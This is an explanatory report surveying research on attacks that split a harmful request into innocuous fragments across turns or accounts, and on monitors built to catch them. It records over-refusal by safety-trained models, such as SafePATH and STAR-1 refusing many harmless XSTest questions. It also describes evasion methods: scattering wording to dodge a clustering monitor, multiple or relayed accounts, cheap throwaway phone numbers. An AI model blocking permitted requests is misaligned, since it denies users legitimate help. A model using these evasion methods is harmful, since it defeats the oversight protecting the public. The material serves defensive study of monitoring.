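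*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, assesses actual risk by combining capability test results with historical cases and expert estimates. Test scores alone don't show how many people would attempt an attack or what else they would need. The report notes that experts disagree about how seriously to take the threat, particularly from people acting alone.

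The disagreement is hard to settle partly because the same numbers can support both sides. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a harmful project requires both knowledge and practical skill, and that splitting raises the chance of having the right knowledge from 25% to 50%. If the chance of managing the practical work is 1%, the chance of success rises from 0.25% to 0.5%. Someone who thinks practical skill is the main obstacle can point out that the project still fails 99.5% of the time. Someone worried about mass casualties can answer that the risk has doubled, and that more people may try once the knowledge is easier to get. The experiments on splitting measure only its effect on knowledge, not whether people can do the practical work.

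## Can a filter that remembers earlier requests catch the combination?

In the experiments on splitting, the filter mostly checked one piece at a time. A monitor that keeps earlier requests could check the pieces together. It would have to find which requests belong together and recognise the larger request they form, without blocking too many people whose requests only look related.

### Seeing all the parts in one text

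The pieces are easiest to find when they are all in the same text. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether models then recognise what the pieces mean together. They used a language model to turn each of 100 harmful requests into two, three or four incomplete fragments. They gave the fragments to fifteen models, either alone or scattered through the text of a book, and asked for "the complete procedure", a question that is harmless by itself. For comparison, they also put the whole original request into the text.

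The table shows the average share of answers that an AI judge considered safe. Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it fully met the harmful request, so some of the "safe" answers may still have given partial help.

| Length of the text | Whole request | Two fragments | Three linked fragments | Four fragments with an unstated link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments only | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
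| About 16,000 word-pieces | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| About 64,000 word-pieces | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

Most of the drop appears in the first row, where there is no book to search through, so length isn't the main problem. Averaged over all the split conditions, GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 78% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 20%.

To check whether the models could put the fragments together at all, Fu and colleagues repeated the test with harmless goals split in the same way. GPT-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, worked out the harmless goal in 95% to 100% of cases. With four fragments in the longest text, it got every harmless goal right but gave a safe answer to only 40% of the harmful ones. The scores for harmless goals move in steps of five points, so they probably rest on few examples, but the gap is large. The model can combine the fragments without checking whether it should help with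 the result.

GPT-oss-20b gave safe answers more often when it had more time to reason. At 16,000 tokens, its share of safe answers rose from 7% with little reasoning to 60% with a medium amount and 76% with a lot. The share of answers in which it failed to recognise the harm fell from 73% to 13%. A monitor that reads a long history with little reasoning may therefore have all the evidence and still miss the combination.

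An instruction can also prompt the model to make the connection. Fu and colleagues told three models to consider what harm the combined information could do before answering. They also measured how often the models refused harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

| Model | Safe answers to split harmful requests | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
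| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

Each refusal rate comes from 300 answers. GPT-5.2's refusals rose from 7 to 40, which is unlikely to be chance, but GPT-4.1's drop from 10 to 5 could easily be due to chance. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer refusals, since Fu and colleagues deliberately chose sensitive ones.

Extra safety training caused more over-refusal. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model, SafePATH and STAR-1. SafePATH raised the share of safe answers to split requests from 34% to 82%, while STAR-1 raised it to 55%, less than half the gain. However, refusals of the harmless XSTest questions rose from 1.6% to 41% with SafePATH and nearly as much, to 36%, with STAR-1.

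The placement of the fragments also mattered for one model. GPT-oss-120b gave safe answers 86% of the time when the fragments were adjacent and 68% when they were scattered. For the smaller GPT-oss-20b, the rates were nearly equal, at 74% and 72%. Collecting the relevant pieces before judging them may therefore help, at least with some models, and monitors that cover many conversations work this way.

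### Judging an answer together with its question

The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* assesses a question together with its answer. This helps because the danger often depends on how much the answer reveals. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, point out that the same series of questions can stay harmless if the model replies with general guidance and become harmful if it supplies practical details. A monitor that reads only the questions will either refuse some people who would have received a harmless answer or let some practical details through.

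But an exchange is still a small unit, so a classifier that looks only at the latest one can't tell when the four-digit code is complete.

### Finding the turn that completes the harm

Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) built an early monitor, a lightweight model that tracks a user's requests through a session to detect a harmful goal behind them. They also assembled DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,641 divided tasks for testing such monitors. Shen and colleagues object that this monitor checks only the user's messages, so it can't measure how much the model has already revealed.

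*THRD* (2026) describes a monitor that also judges answers, but only after the user has received them. If an answer helped with something suspicious, the monitor raises the risk score for the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful answer rarely amounts to a complete violation, so there is still time to stop the conversation. Checking afterwards also avoids generating answers that are then thrown away. This works for every answer except the last one the attacker needs, because raising the risk score for the fifth turn can't take back a fourth digit the user already has.

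TurnGate, the monitor that Shen and colleagues built, holds back each answer until it has read it together with the whole conversation. Its task is to find the first turn t\* at which the answer would give the user enough information to carry out the harmful goal:

t\* = the smallest t for which Suff(history, question t, answer t) = 1

Suff equals 1 if a capable person could reach the goal with everything in the conversation so far, including the pending answer. If Suff never equals 1, t\* is infinite. For the code, t\* is 4 if the lock allows only one attempt. If it allows ten, t\* is 3, because only ten codes remain by then. So even in this simple case, the right moment to block depends on the lock's attempt limit, which is outside the conversation.

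Shen and colleagues train the monitor by rewarding or penalising it according to when it blocks:

- If the conversation is benign, it earns a reward for never blocking and pays a penalty for blocking at any point.
- If the conversation is harmful, it earns a reward for blocking exactly at t\* and pays a penalty for blocking later or not at all.
- If it blocks a harmful conversation too early, at turn η, it pays a smaller penalty that shrinks as η approaches t\*.

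In one version, the penalty for an early block is c × (1 − η/t\*), where c sets how much early blocks matter. Blocking at the second turn when t\* is the fourth gives a penalty of c/2. Early blocks are penalised because, before t\*, the attacker doesn't yet have enough to do harm, and his conversation may look just like an honest one. A monitor that learns to block him at the second turn is likely to block honest people there too.

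To get training data, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, in twenty conversations each. An AI evaluator marked the turn at which each attack succeeded. They paired these 8,000 conversations with 8,000 benign ones that use similar technical vocabulary, so that the monitor couldn't rely on alarming words. They report that TurnGate detects harmful intent substantially better than earlier monitors and keeps over-refusal low, including with attack methods and models it was not trained on.

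The matched conversations make this a better test than most, but their goals differ from those of the harmful ones, so the test shows whether a monitor can tell two goals apart when the vocabulary is similar. It doesn't cover the administrator and the fraudster, who want the same notice and may ask for it in the same words. Shen and colleagues also removed the attacker's failed attempts from the harmful conversations. In a real conversation, those failures might give a monitor more evidence.

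The same approach can work for pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) deals with image stories in which every panel looks harmless but the sequence is hateful. It proposes a monitor that reads the requests in order before the service draws the next panel, and it reports a high detection rate with very few false alarms. Only the service that draws the panels can do this, because a platform where people share finished stories doesn't have the requests and has to judge the story afterwards.

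### Memory attached to an account

A user can get around a monitor that only tracks the current conversation by starting a new one. One remedy is to keep a history for each account. Brown and colleagues, whose biology test measured the gain from splitting, propose blocking a user once that user's accumulated requests and answers point to misuse, which should have no noticeable effect on other users.

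A user's history can also include refusals, which a monitor could count as evidence. In the biology test, GPT-5 answered only 48% of the narrower questions, so an attacker using one account would have accumulated many refusals. But complaints about Fable 5 and OpenAI's filters show that legitimate biologists accumulate them too, so the count would partly measure how strict the filter had been with that person before. If one false alarm makes the next more likely, a legitimate user may find it harder and harder to get an answer.

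An account history also covers only one account, and attackers can open several.

### Comparing conversations from different accounts

Davis Brown, who led the biology test, also led *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor for attacks spread over many accounts. The team first built such an attack for the monitor to detect. A coordinating model divided a hacking task among several agents and described each part as ordinary engineering work. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

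Their new monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request and its conversation a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model represents the conversation's meaning as numbers, and the system places it in a group of similar conversations from any account.
3. The system checks whether this conversation looks suspicious enough for a closer look, or whether the group has collected several moderately suspicious ones.
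4. If either is true, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the group together and decides whether to block the request.

The third step lets weak evidence add up across people. Five conversations that each look too harmless to block can still trigger a review if they resemble each other. The grouping also keeps the work manageable, since the system compares a new conversation with a summary of each group instead of with every earlier conversation.

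To test the monitor, the researchers hid distributed attacks among real records of programming agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its requests.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | With memory across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
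| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | With memory across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | With memory across accounts | 85% | 4.3% |

Memory clearly helped. To catch 85% of the attacks in the larger stream, the standard monitor had to block about twice as many benign conversations as the new one. The new monitor also reacted earlier, taking about 25 harmful steps to detect an attack in the slowest cases, compared with 37 for a standard monitor that caught fewer attacks. But 25 steps still give an attacker a lot of help, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as the benign traffic grew.

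The false alarm rate is also high for a commercial service. In one of the researchers' examples, 272 harmful conversations are mixed with 27,200 benign ones. Blocking 1.5% of the benign conversations would affect about 400 of them, which is more than the total number of harmful ones. The definition of harm was artificial too. The "attacks" were exercises from hacking competitions, which the test policy prohibited to provide something realistic to detect. The researchers don't claim that services should refuse such exercises, and a real service that did would block many students.

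Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that varying the wording could scatter an attack over neighbouring groups and delay the review, so the final version looks at several related groups at once. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in a group's memory too long and cause many false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious examples. Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variants of the same trick from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues still conclude that someone who disguises the parts well enough can complete some of the work.

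### Finding a shared purpose without knowing who asked

Grouping requests by similarity works only if the pieces resemble each other, and often they don't. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of a robotics project, which might involve questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary embedding model would put these questions far apart, although they serve one purpose.

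*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by training an embedding model on divided tasks. The training pulls the pieces of each harmful task and the original request together, and pushes benign requests away from them. It doesn't pull benign requests towards each other, because a variant that did was much worse at detection.

When a request arrives, TwinGate first looks for an earlier one with almost the same literal meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier verdict. Otherwise, it uses the trained model to look for an earlier request that seems to serve the same harmful purpose, and blocks the new one if the match is close enough. It ignores who sent the requests. The first piece of an attack usually passes because there is nothing to match it with.

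TwinGate blocked at least one piece of about 77% of harmful tasks that were not in the training data, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. The first block came at position 2.65 on average, after the attacker had already received one or two answers. Requiring three matching earlier requests instead of one lowered detection to 51% and moved the average first block to position 4.11. Waiting for more evidence normally makes a verdict more reliable, but here the service has to answer more of the attacker's questions to collect it.

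The 0.2% false-alarm rate is per request, so someone who sent 100 benign requests would have about an 18% chance of being blocked at least once if false alarms were independent. Repeating earlier verdicts keeps the system consistent but would also repeat mistakes. If TwinGate wrongly blocked the administrator's question about warning signs, it would also block the next person who asked nearly the same question.

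Sun, Li and colleagues also tested the monitor by Yueh-Han and colleagues on the same stream and found that it wrongly blocked more than 10% of benign requests. This is little evidence of how well the monitor works in its intended use, because it was designed to follow one person's session and this test gave it a window of requests from unrelated people.

Liao and colleagues trained a small embedding model to match requests by purpose. It retrieves the earlier requests most likely to belong with the new one, and a larger model then judges them together. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the system detected 52% of the questions that belonged to harmful tasks when it retrieved one earlier request, and 74% when it retrieved five. About 91% of the judge's "harmful" verdicts were correct in both cases. With one retrieved request, a larger judge, Qwen3-14B, gave fewer wrong "harmful" verdicts but detected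 only 39% of the questions that belonged to harmful tasks.

The search worked well among unrelated requests. In a store of 50,000 real user questions, the best match came from the same task 96% of the time. The rate fell to 77% when Liao and colleagues added five similar questions from other tasks for each test question. When they also added further competing tasks, the five search models they compared found the right match for 88% to 96% of benign questions but only 51% to 62% of harmful ones.

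So heavy traffic is less of a problem than users asking about related subjects. This is a problem for the administrator, because her question about a realistic notice resembles questions from other offices running phishing exercises and from fraudsters. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence could block benign users by combining unrelated questions, and they present it as a tool for monitoring and sorting cases rather than a complete defence.

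### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Test collections usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. This matters because the number of false alarms depends on how many conversations are benign.

Suppose that 10 of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor detects 99% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of benign ones. It catches 9.9 of the 10 and flags about 10,000 benign conversations. The probability that a flagged conversation is harmful is

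0.99 × 10 / (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990) ≈ 0.1%

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the monitor can be described as 99% accurate. Blocking every flagged conversation would make sense only if one missed harm were at least as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. That may be true when the harm is help with a biological weapon, but it's much harder to argue when the harm is a deceptive office email.

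Improving detection from 99% to 100% would hardly change the result. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could flag only about one benign conversation in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was below that, researchers would need to test about 300,000 benign conversations without a false alarm. A monitor that raised no false alarms in 27,200 benign conversations could still plausibly have a true false-alarm rate as high as one in 9,000.

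The same arithmetic applies to the test by Liao and colleagues, in which 91% of the questions the judge flagged were harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that half the questions in such a test are harmful. A judge that caught 74% of them with that accuracy would also flag about 7% of the benign ones. If only 10 cases in a million were harmful, the same judge would flag about 70,000 benign cases to catch seven harmful ones, so only about one flagged case in 10,000 would be harmful.

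A second check can remove many of these false alarms. Suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful conversations that the first check flagged.

| Stage | Harmful conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| After a second check that wrongly confirms 1% | 9.4 | 100 | 8.6% |
| After a second check that wrongly confirms 20% | 9.4 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

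The last row is there because the second check is harder to get right than the first. The only benign conversations that reach it are ones that already looked suspicious, so a check that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary traffic may well flag 20% of these. The second check helps most if it uses evidence that the first didn't have. In the monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the second model reads related conversations from other accounts, which may show that several people are splitting an attack between them or that a suspicious phrase was innocent.

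Checking in two stages also saves money. If the second check costs 100 times as much as the first, using it on 1% of conversations doubles the total cost, while using it on all of them multiplies it by 101. In the tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, about 99% of the traffic had almost no extra delay because it skipped the slow review.

However, the second check reviews only what the first one flags, so if the first flags only 20% of distributed attacks, even a perfect second check will catch no more than 20%. This is why their monitor also starts a review when a group has accumulated many moderate scores, even if no single conversation looks alarming. A service can also lower the first check's threshold to send more traffic to the second, if it can pay for the extra reviews.

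### What longer memory costs in privacy

A service has to store and search earlier requests to connect them with a new one. Nearly all of these requests come from people who have done nothing wrong. In the example with a million conversations, the service would have to keep 999,990 benign conversations to find links between 10 harmful ones. Liao and colleagues list privacy, consent, storage time and access to the data among the problems a service would have to solve before using their method.

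Leaving out account names solves only part of the privacy problem. TwinGate doesn't need the sender's identity, but it stores a numerical summary of what each person asked. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and disputes at work, and a rare enough question may identify one person even without a name attached.

The service can store less data because TwinGate merges similar old requests into one representative entry when storage is full. Sun, Li and colleagues found that detection held up well when the store had room for only 25% of the traffic, declined noticeably at 15%, and became much worse at 10%. But merging works best for common questions. An unusual question, which may be the most revealing one in the store, has nothing similar to merge with.

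Memory also runs out quickly. One graphics processor in their tests could hold about 6 million requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second. A service can buy more storage, but with any limit, an attacker can wait until the earlier requests are deleted. Deleting everything after a day protects users' privacy better, but it lets the service miss an attacker who asks one question every two days.

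OpenAI's safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, are a less intrusive kind of memory. They suit cases like self-harm, where an earlier conversation contained a warning sign, but work less well for decomposition, because each piece of a well-divided task looks ordinary and wouldn't trigger a note. To recognise the pieces later, a monitor has to keep a record of ordinary requests too.

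Shared memory also makes a block hard to explain. If the filter refuses the administrator's question because it resembles three questions from other accounts, the service can't show her those questions without violating the other users' privacy. She therefore can't point out that she has nothing to do with them.

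## What if the service cannot tell who is combining the answers?

If a filter refuses the administrator because three strangers asked related questions, it has treated four people as one. It can also mistake a fraudster with four accounts for four separate customers. In their August 2026 preprint, Sun and colleagues ask whether any filter can avoid both mistakes.

A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for instance because they come from one account. An access coalition is whoever collects the answers, whether one person or several working together. The service sees only the linkable groups, but the harm depends on which answers the coalition can combine.

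A service can miss an attack if it groups too few requests together, or mistake unrelated people for one attacker if it groups too many. It can make both mistakes with the same traffic. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (2026) describes servers that pool AI accounts and sell access to them. Several customers use one server, and the AI company sees only the relay. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of passing nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. Moonshot allegedly relied on 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it used all of them in that period, each account carried an average of about 56 requests, possibly from dozens of people. A monitor that tracked each account separately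 would have treated those people as one user. It would also have split the activity of Moonshot, which received every answer, across thousands of accounts.

### Two worlds with the same requests

Suppose three new accounts each send one question. The first asks for the warning signs of phishing, the second for a realistic notice, and the third for a way to record who clicked. The accounts might belong to administrators at three companies, each of whom needs help with one part of an exercise, or they might all belong to a fraudster who combines the answers on his own computer. The wording, timing and account details are identical in both cases.

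A filter's decisions depend on what it receives and perhaps on a random number, so with the same random number it makes the same decisions in both worlds. If it answers all three questions, it serves three honest people in one world but misses a harm in the other. If it blocks the notice, it refuses an honest administrator in one world and stops the fraudster in the other. The service can't tell from the block which of these happened.

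Analysing the same requests more thoroughly doesn't help. Sun and colleagues prove this for anything the service computes from the requests, including summaries, similarity scores, the model's internal activity and drafts of the answer. These are the same in both worlds because the input is the same. Checking a draft can still reduce harm if the service releases a less useful answer, but it doesn't reveal where that answer will go.

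This argument shows that both worlds are possible, but they may not be equally likely. If honest people almost never asked for such a notice from a new account, the three requests would be good evidence of fraud, and blocking them would be sensible. How well a filter can work therefore depends on how many honest users look like the attacker.

### What it costs honest users to stop an attack

Sun and colleagues call an honest request for the same help that an attack step asks for a matched control. Their main theorem assumes that the attacker tries each part once. It also assumes that, for each part, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that part, whatever the service knows about them. The lowest attack success rate that any filter can guarantee is then

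success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

- B is the average number of matched controls that the filter blocks during one attack.
- D is the number it would have to block to be certain of stopping the attack. For a single task, D is the number of matched controls for the part that the fewest honest people ask for. If the filter has to protect several tasks, D is the sum of these numbers.

If a prohibited task has three parts and nine honest people ask for each part, the service receives 27 matched controls along with the attacker's three requests. The filter only has to deny the attacker one part, but it can't tell his request for that part from the nine honest ones, so D is 9. To be certain of stopping the attack, it has to block all ten requests, including nine of the 27 matched controls, or a third.

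Halving the attacker's success means blocking 4.5 honest requests on average. The filter can do this by tossing a coin once, then blocking all ten requests for the chosen part if it lands heads and none if it lands tails.

Spreading the blocks evenly works less well. If the filter blocks each of the 30 requests with a probability of one in six, it also turns away 4.5 honest requests on average, but the attacker gets all three parts with probability (5/6)³, or about 58%, instead of 50%. The attacker does better because some of the blocks are wasted on an attacker who has already been refused another part.

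The number of people who ask for the more popular parts doesn't affect D. If 50 people want warning signs, 30 want click records and nine want a realistic notice, D is still 9. Stopping an attack therefore disappoints many people only if all of its parts are common. If the service grows tenfold and 90 people ask for each part, D is still a third of the matched controls, but it rises to 90, so ten times as many people are disappointed.

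The theorem describes a filter that is much better than any real one, because it has exact information about which part each request supplies and which requests belong to the same linkable group. A filter with less information can at best match it.

### When honest users are recognisable

The filter can stop the attack while refusing fewer honest requests if something about the accounts distinguishes honest users from the attacker. Suppose that all nine honest requests for a notice come from one training company, which always uses the same account. The filter can block the first request for a notice from any unrecognized account and allow later ones. It then refuses the attacker, who uses a new account, and only one of the company's requests instead of all nine.

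Sun and colleagues calculated this effect for 91 tasks with 11,393 matched controls. When the honest requests for each part came from one recognisable group, the ideal filter reduced attack success to zero by blocking about 0.80% of the matched controls, or one per task. When every honest user arrived through a new group, the same protection required blocking 17.54% of them, about 22 times as many. The wording of the requests was the same in both calculations, and only the grouping differed.

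They also sampled 800 random groupings between these extremes. With 1% of matched controls blocked, the median attack success was 80% against a filter that treated new groups as suspicious. In nine out of ten groupings, it was between 36% and 91%. Public data don't show how honest users are really grouped, so this range can't be used to predict what a particular service could achieve.

Repeated attempts remove the advantage of being able to recognise users. When the service blocks 1% of benign requests, the attack success rate in the favourable case, where it can recognise users, rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

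Even without repeated attempts, this defence disadvantages new users. Researchers studying online reputation found a similar problem long before chatbots. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises work by Friedman and Resnick, who found that when people can easily change their names, others have to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient. The training company gets through because it has a history, but the administrator has just opened an account to prepare her first exercise and has none.

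### Ten policies and 91 tasks

To also test real filters, Sun and colleagues wrote artificial programming tasks in cybersecurity and ran them only in an isolated environment. Two commercial models refused all 491 tasks that entered the screening. A weaker model could split 262 of them into parts that the protected service answered correctly and that worked when combined. The main collection contains the 91 tasks for which every part had at least ten matched controls.

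These tasks have 365 parts, called operations, each a piece of a program with its own tests. Language models made the matched controls by rewriting the attack requests for other settings, organisations and languages. A rewritten request counted only if its answer passed the same tests as the original's. For each part, the experiment rotated which request was the attacker's, so a filter couldn't succeed by recognising a particular wording.

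The researchers considered a policy usable if it blocked at most 1% of the matched controls and at most 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated requests. They chose each filter's threshold on one set of tasks and tested it on 21 others. The attacker had one attempt at each part.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched controls blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
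| Classifier based on words and letter patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 0% | 0.5% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary of earlier requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Judge that also reads task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Judge that reads a record of supplied parts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
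| Matching requests to known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of every part | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

All ten policies either let nearly every attack through or exceeded a cap. Only eight of them are working filters, since one is having no defence and another uses information that no real service has. The best filter within both caps stopped only 2.4% of attacks.

The filters did no better on 11 families of tasks that were not in their training data. Those that stayed within the caps let at least 99% of attacks through. The filter with the running summary reduced attack success to 2.5%, but it blocked 65% of the matched controls. Even when the researchers used the test results to choose new thresholds, the best filter let 96% of attacks through at the 1% cap.

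These percentages are weak evidence about how well the published monitors work in the settings they were built for. Three of the filters blocked nothing at the chosen thresholds. The adapted version of TwinGate read only the first 64 word-pieces, about 4% of a typical request. Four filters used a language model with 2 billion parameters as a judge and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched controls opened with more than 400 characters of background text, so the judge's input didn't include the actual question.

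Sun and colleagues found these faults themselves. When they removed the background text and rescored the requests, the filters still failed to distinguish the original attack requests from the matched controls. The finding that the two look alike is therefore more reliable than the individual figures in the table.

It is also compatible with the better results that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues reported for their own monitor, because most honest users in their test wanted something different from the attacker. They say the monitor helps when an attack's pieces leave enough repeated, related evidence to form a cluster. In the test by Sun and colleagues, honest users also produced that kind of evidence.

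### Understanding the request doesn't show who collects the answers

The last policy in the table uses an exact list of which part each request supplies, so its results show how much a perfect understanding of language would help. With a single record for all traffic, it stopped every attack but also blocked 22.3% of the matched controls, because the parts that different honest people ask for can also add up to a complete task. With a separate record for each linkable group, it blocked no matched controls, but an attacker who used a new identity for each part always succeeded.

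The researchers compared this policy with an imaginary one that also takes into account who receives each answer. The imaginary policy stops every attack without blocking anyone else. Both policies are based on a perfect understanding of the requests, so the whole difference in results comes from knowing who combines the answers.

Several of the real filters were good at recognising the parts. Given one request for a part and one ordinary request, five of the eight scoring methods would rank them correctly about 97% to 99% of the time. But this didn't help the filters find the attacker. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the unfamiliar tasks, the typical filter blocked attack requests only 1.03 times as often as matched controls.

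A better language model could still help if the wording of the requests reveals who wrote them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tests whether language models can link pseudonymous accounts belonging to the same person, across platforms or over time. It also reports that AI agents can already identify people from anonymous profiles reasonably well. A service could use such a method to connect an attacker's accounts. This doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument, which concerns cases where the visible evidence is the same. But the method depends on people leaving personal traces in their writing, and in this experiment AI models wrote the requests. It would also let the service link the accounts of people who have good reasons to keep a medical question separate from their work.

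### How far the result applies

The 17.54% depends on how the researchers built their collection. Each part has between 10 and 53 matched controls because that is how many rewritten requests passed the tests. Those counts don't measure how many people would ask for such a thing. Some parts of a real dangerous project may be so specialised that few honest users want them. D is then small, and the service can stop the attack by refusing a few people. The result is most discouraging for tasks that consist entirely of common requests, like the phishing campaign.

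The refusal rate also depends on which benign requests it is measured against. In one of the simulations, only 0.061% of benign requests were matched controls. A policy based on exact knowledge of the parts would have blocked about a quarter of those to stop every attack, or roughly 155 refusals per million benign requests. A company worried about a catastrophe might gladly accept that rate.

Sun and colleagues point out this effect but prefer to count only matched controls, because adding unrelated traffic lowers a filter's refusal rate without making it any better at finding attackers. Their measure also shows that the 155 refusals would fall on people doing the kind of work the filter monitors, such as security staff. The low figure relies on a perfect list of parts for 23 artificial tasks. A real policy covers far more tasks, and no service has such a list for them.

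All the tasks are small cybersecurity programs, and the protected service was a DeepSeek model as it behaved on 30 July 2026. The theorem doesn't depend on either choice, but the measured rates might. The researchers count an attack as successful once the service has released every part. They had already removed the 229 of 491 tasks whose parts didn't work or didn't fit together, so in practice an attacker would fail more often than in this test, even with no filter.

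The most important assumption is that the service can't link the attacker's identities. Real attackers try to prevent such linking but don't always succeed. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer of malicious software who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement, then abandoned it. OpenAI still detected the activity and banned the whole cluster of accounts, so opening a new account isn't enough to make someone unlinkable. The case is limited evidence, though, because some of the requests were suspicious by themselves, including one about changing antivirus settings, and because OpenAI can't report cases it never detected.

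Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a much larger case. The company used IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies to link about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI laboratories, which had used them to copy Claude's abilities. In one of the campaigns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing also helped identify the accounts. This supports the view that evidence about who is sending requests can reveal what a single request doesn't.

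But those campaigns involved over 16 million exchanges, and their repetitive structure made them stand out. The tasks in the experiment have four parts on average. An attacker who sends four requests leaves an investigator much less to compare.

Research on other kinds of manipulation has the same limit. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) ranks accounts for investigation by how often they take part in suspicious activity. This method works when the same linkable accounts keep returning, but may fail against one-off attacks or disposable identities.

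### What escapes the result

The theorem applies to services whose only evidence is the requests and imperfect links between accounts. A service can avoid its limits by obtaining other evidence or by making the answers harder to combine.

The most direct way to tell who is combining the answers is to identify users reliably. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party pretends to be many. *Identity Amortization* (2026) recounts Douceur's result that a distributed system can't in general prevent this without a central authority for identities. An AI company can act as that authority itself, or rely on one, and refuse service to anyone whose identity it can't confirm. If each person had only one account, the company could keep a record for each person by keeping one for each account.

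Identity checks would still not detect several people who share their answers, or a verified customer who passes on requests for others. They also reduce privacy and access, since many people have good reasons not to show a passport before asking a question. One possible compromise is a pseudonym that is free but can't be replaced with another, which Friedman and Resnick proposed and showed how to build with standard cryptography. A service could then recognise a returning user without knowing her name.

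A service can also make new accounts expensive, but the usual check by text message adds little to the cost. The Jerusalem Post reports on a study in the journal *Science* which found that sellers offer throwaway phone numbers for these checks, typically for less than 30 US cents each. Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*, gives a lowest price of 8 cents. These prices are for online platforms in general, and AI services may have stricter checks. According to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers collected the data, prices are high in Japan and Australia because of the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo identification, so regulation can raise the price of a false identity.

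An attacker who needs four accounts at 30 cents each pays $1.20. If a new account cost $20, he would pay $80 and an honest user would pay $20. Someone planning thousands of frauds might give up at that price, but someone with one valuable target probably wouldn't. The attacker's extra cost shrinks if he can use the same resource for several accounts. A phone contract that costs $20 but can verify ten accounts adds only $2 to the price of each.

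The remaining option is to control how people use the outputs. Sun and colleagues mention limited permissions, restricted tools and isolated environments in which the service runs a program itself. In the phishing exercise, a service could send the test notice directly, and only to staff at a company that had confirmed the exercise. The fraudster could still request the notice, but the service wouldn't send it to his victims. It wouldn't need to guess his intentions from his wording, because it would rely on the company's confirmation instead.

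This works only while the output stays under the service's control. If the fraudster can read the notice on his screen, he can copy it and send it himself. Such controls therefore suit actions an AI agent carries out, like sending messages or running code, much better than explanations and other text a person can copy.

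## What can a service do besides answering or refusing?

When the administrator asks for a realistic notice, the service can explain what such notices usually look like without writing one, pass her request to a weaker model, or lift some restrictions once she has proved who she is. It can also answer now and restrict her account later if her requests keep setting off its filters. Most of the published figures on these measures come from the companies that use them.

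### Answering part of a request

Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. In a safe completion, the model helps as far as the policy allows and leaves out the rest.

The paper compares two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance, one phrased as a calculation exercise and the other as a request for instructions. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. GPT-5 withheld the numbers even in its answer to the first. It pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data instead, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

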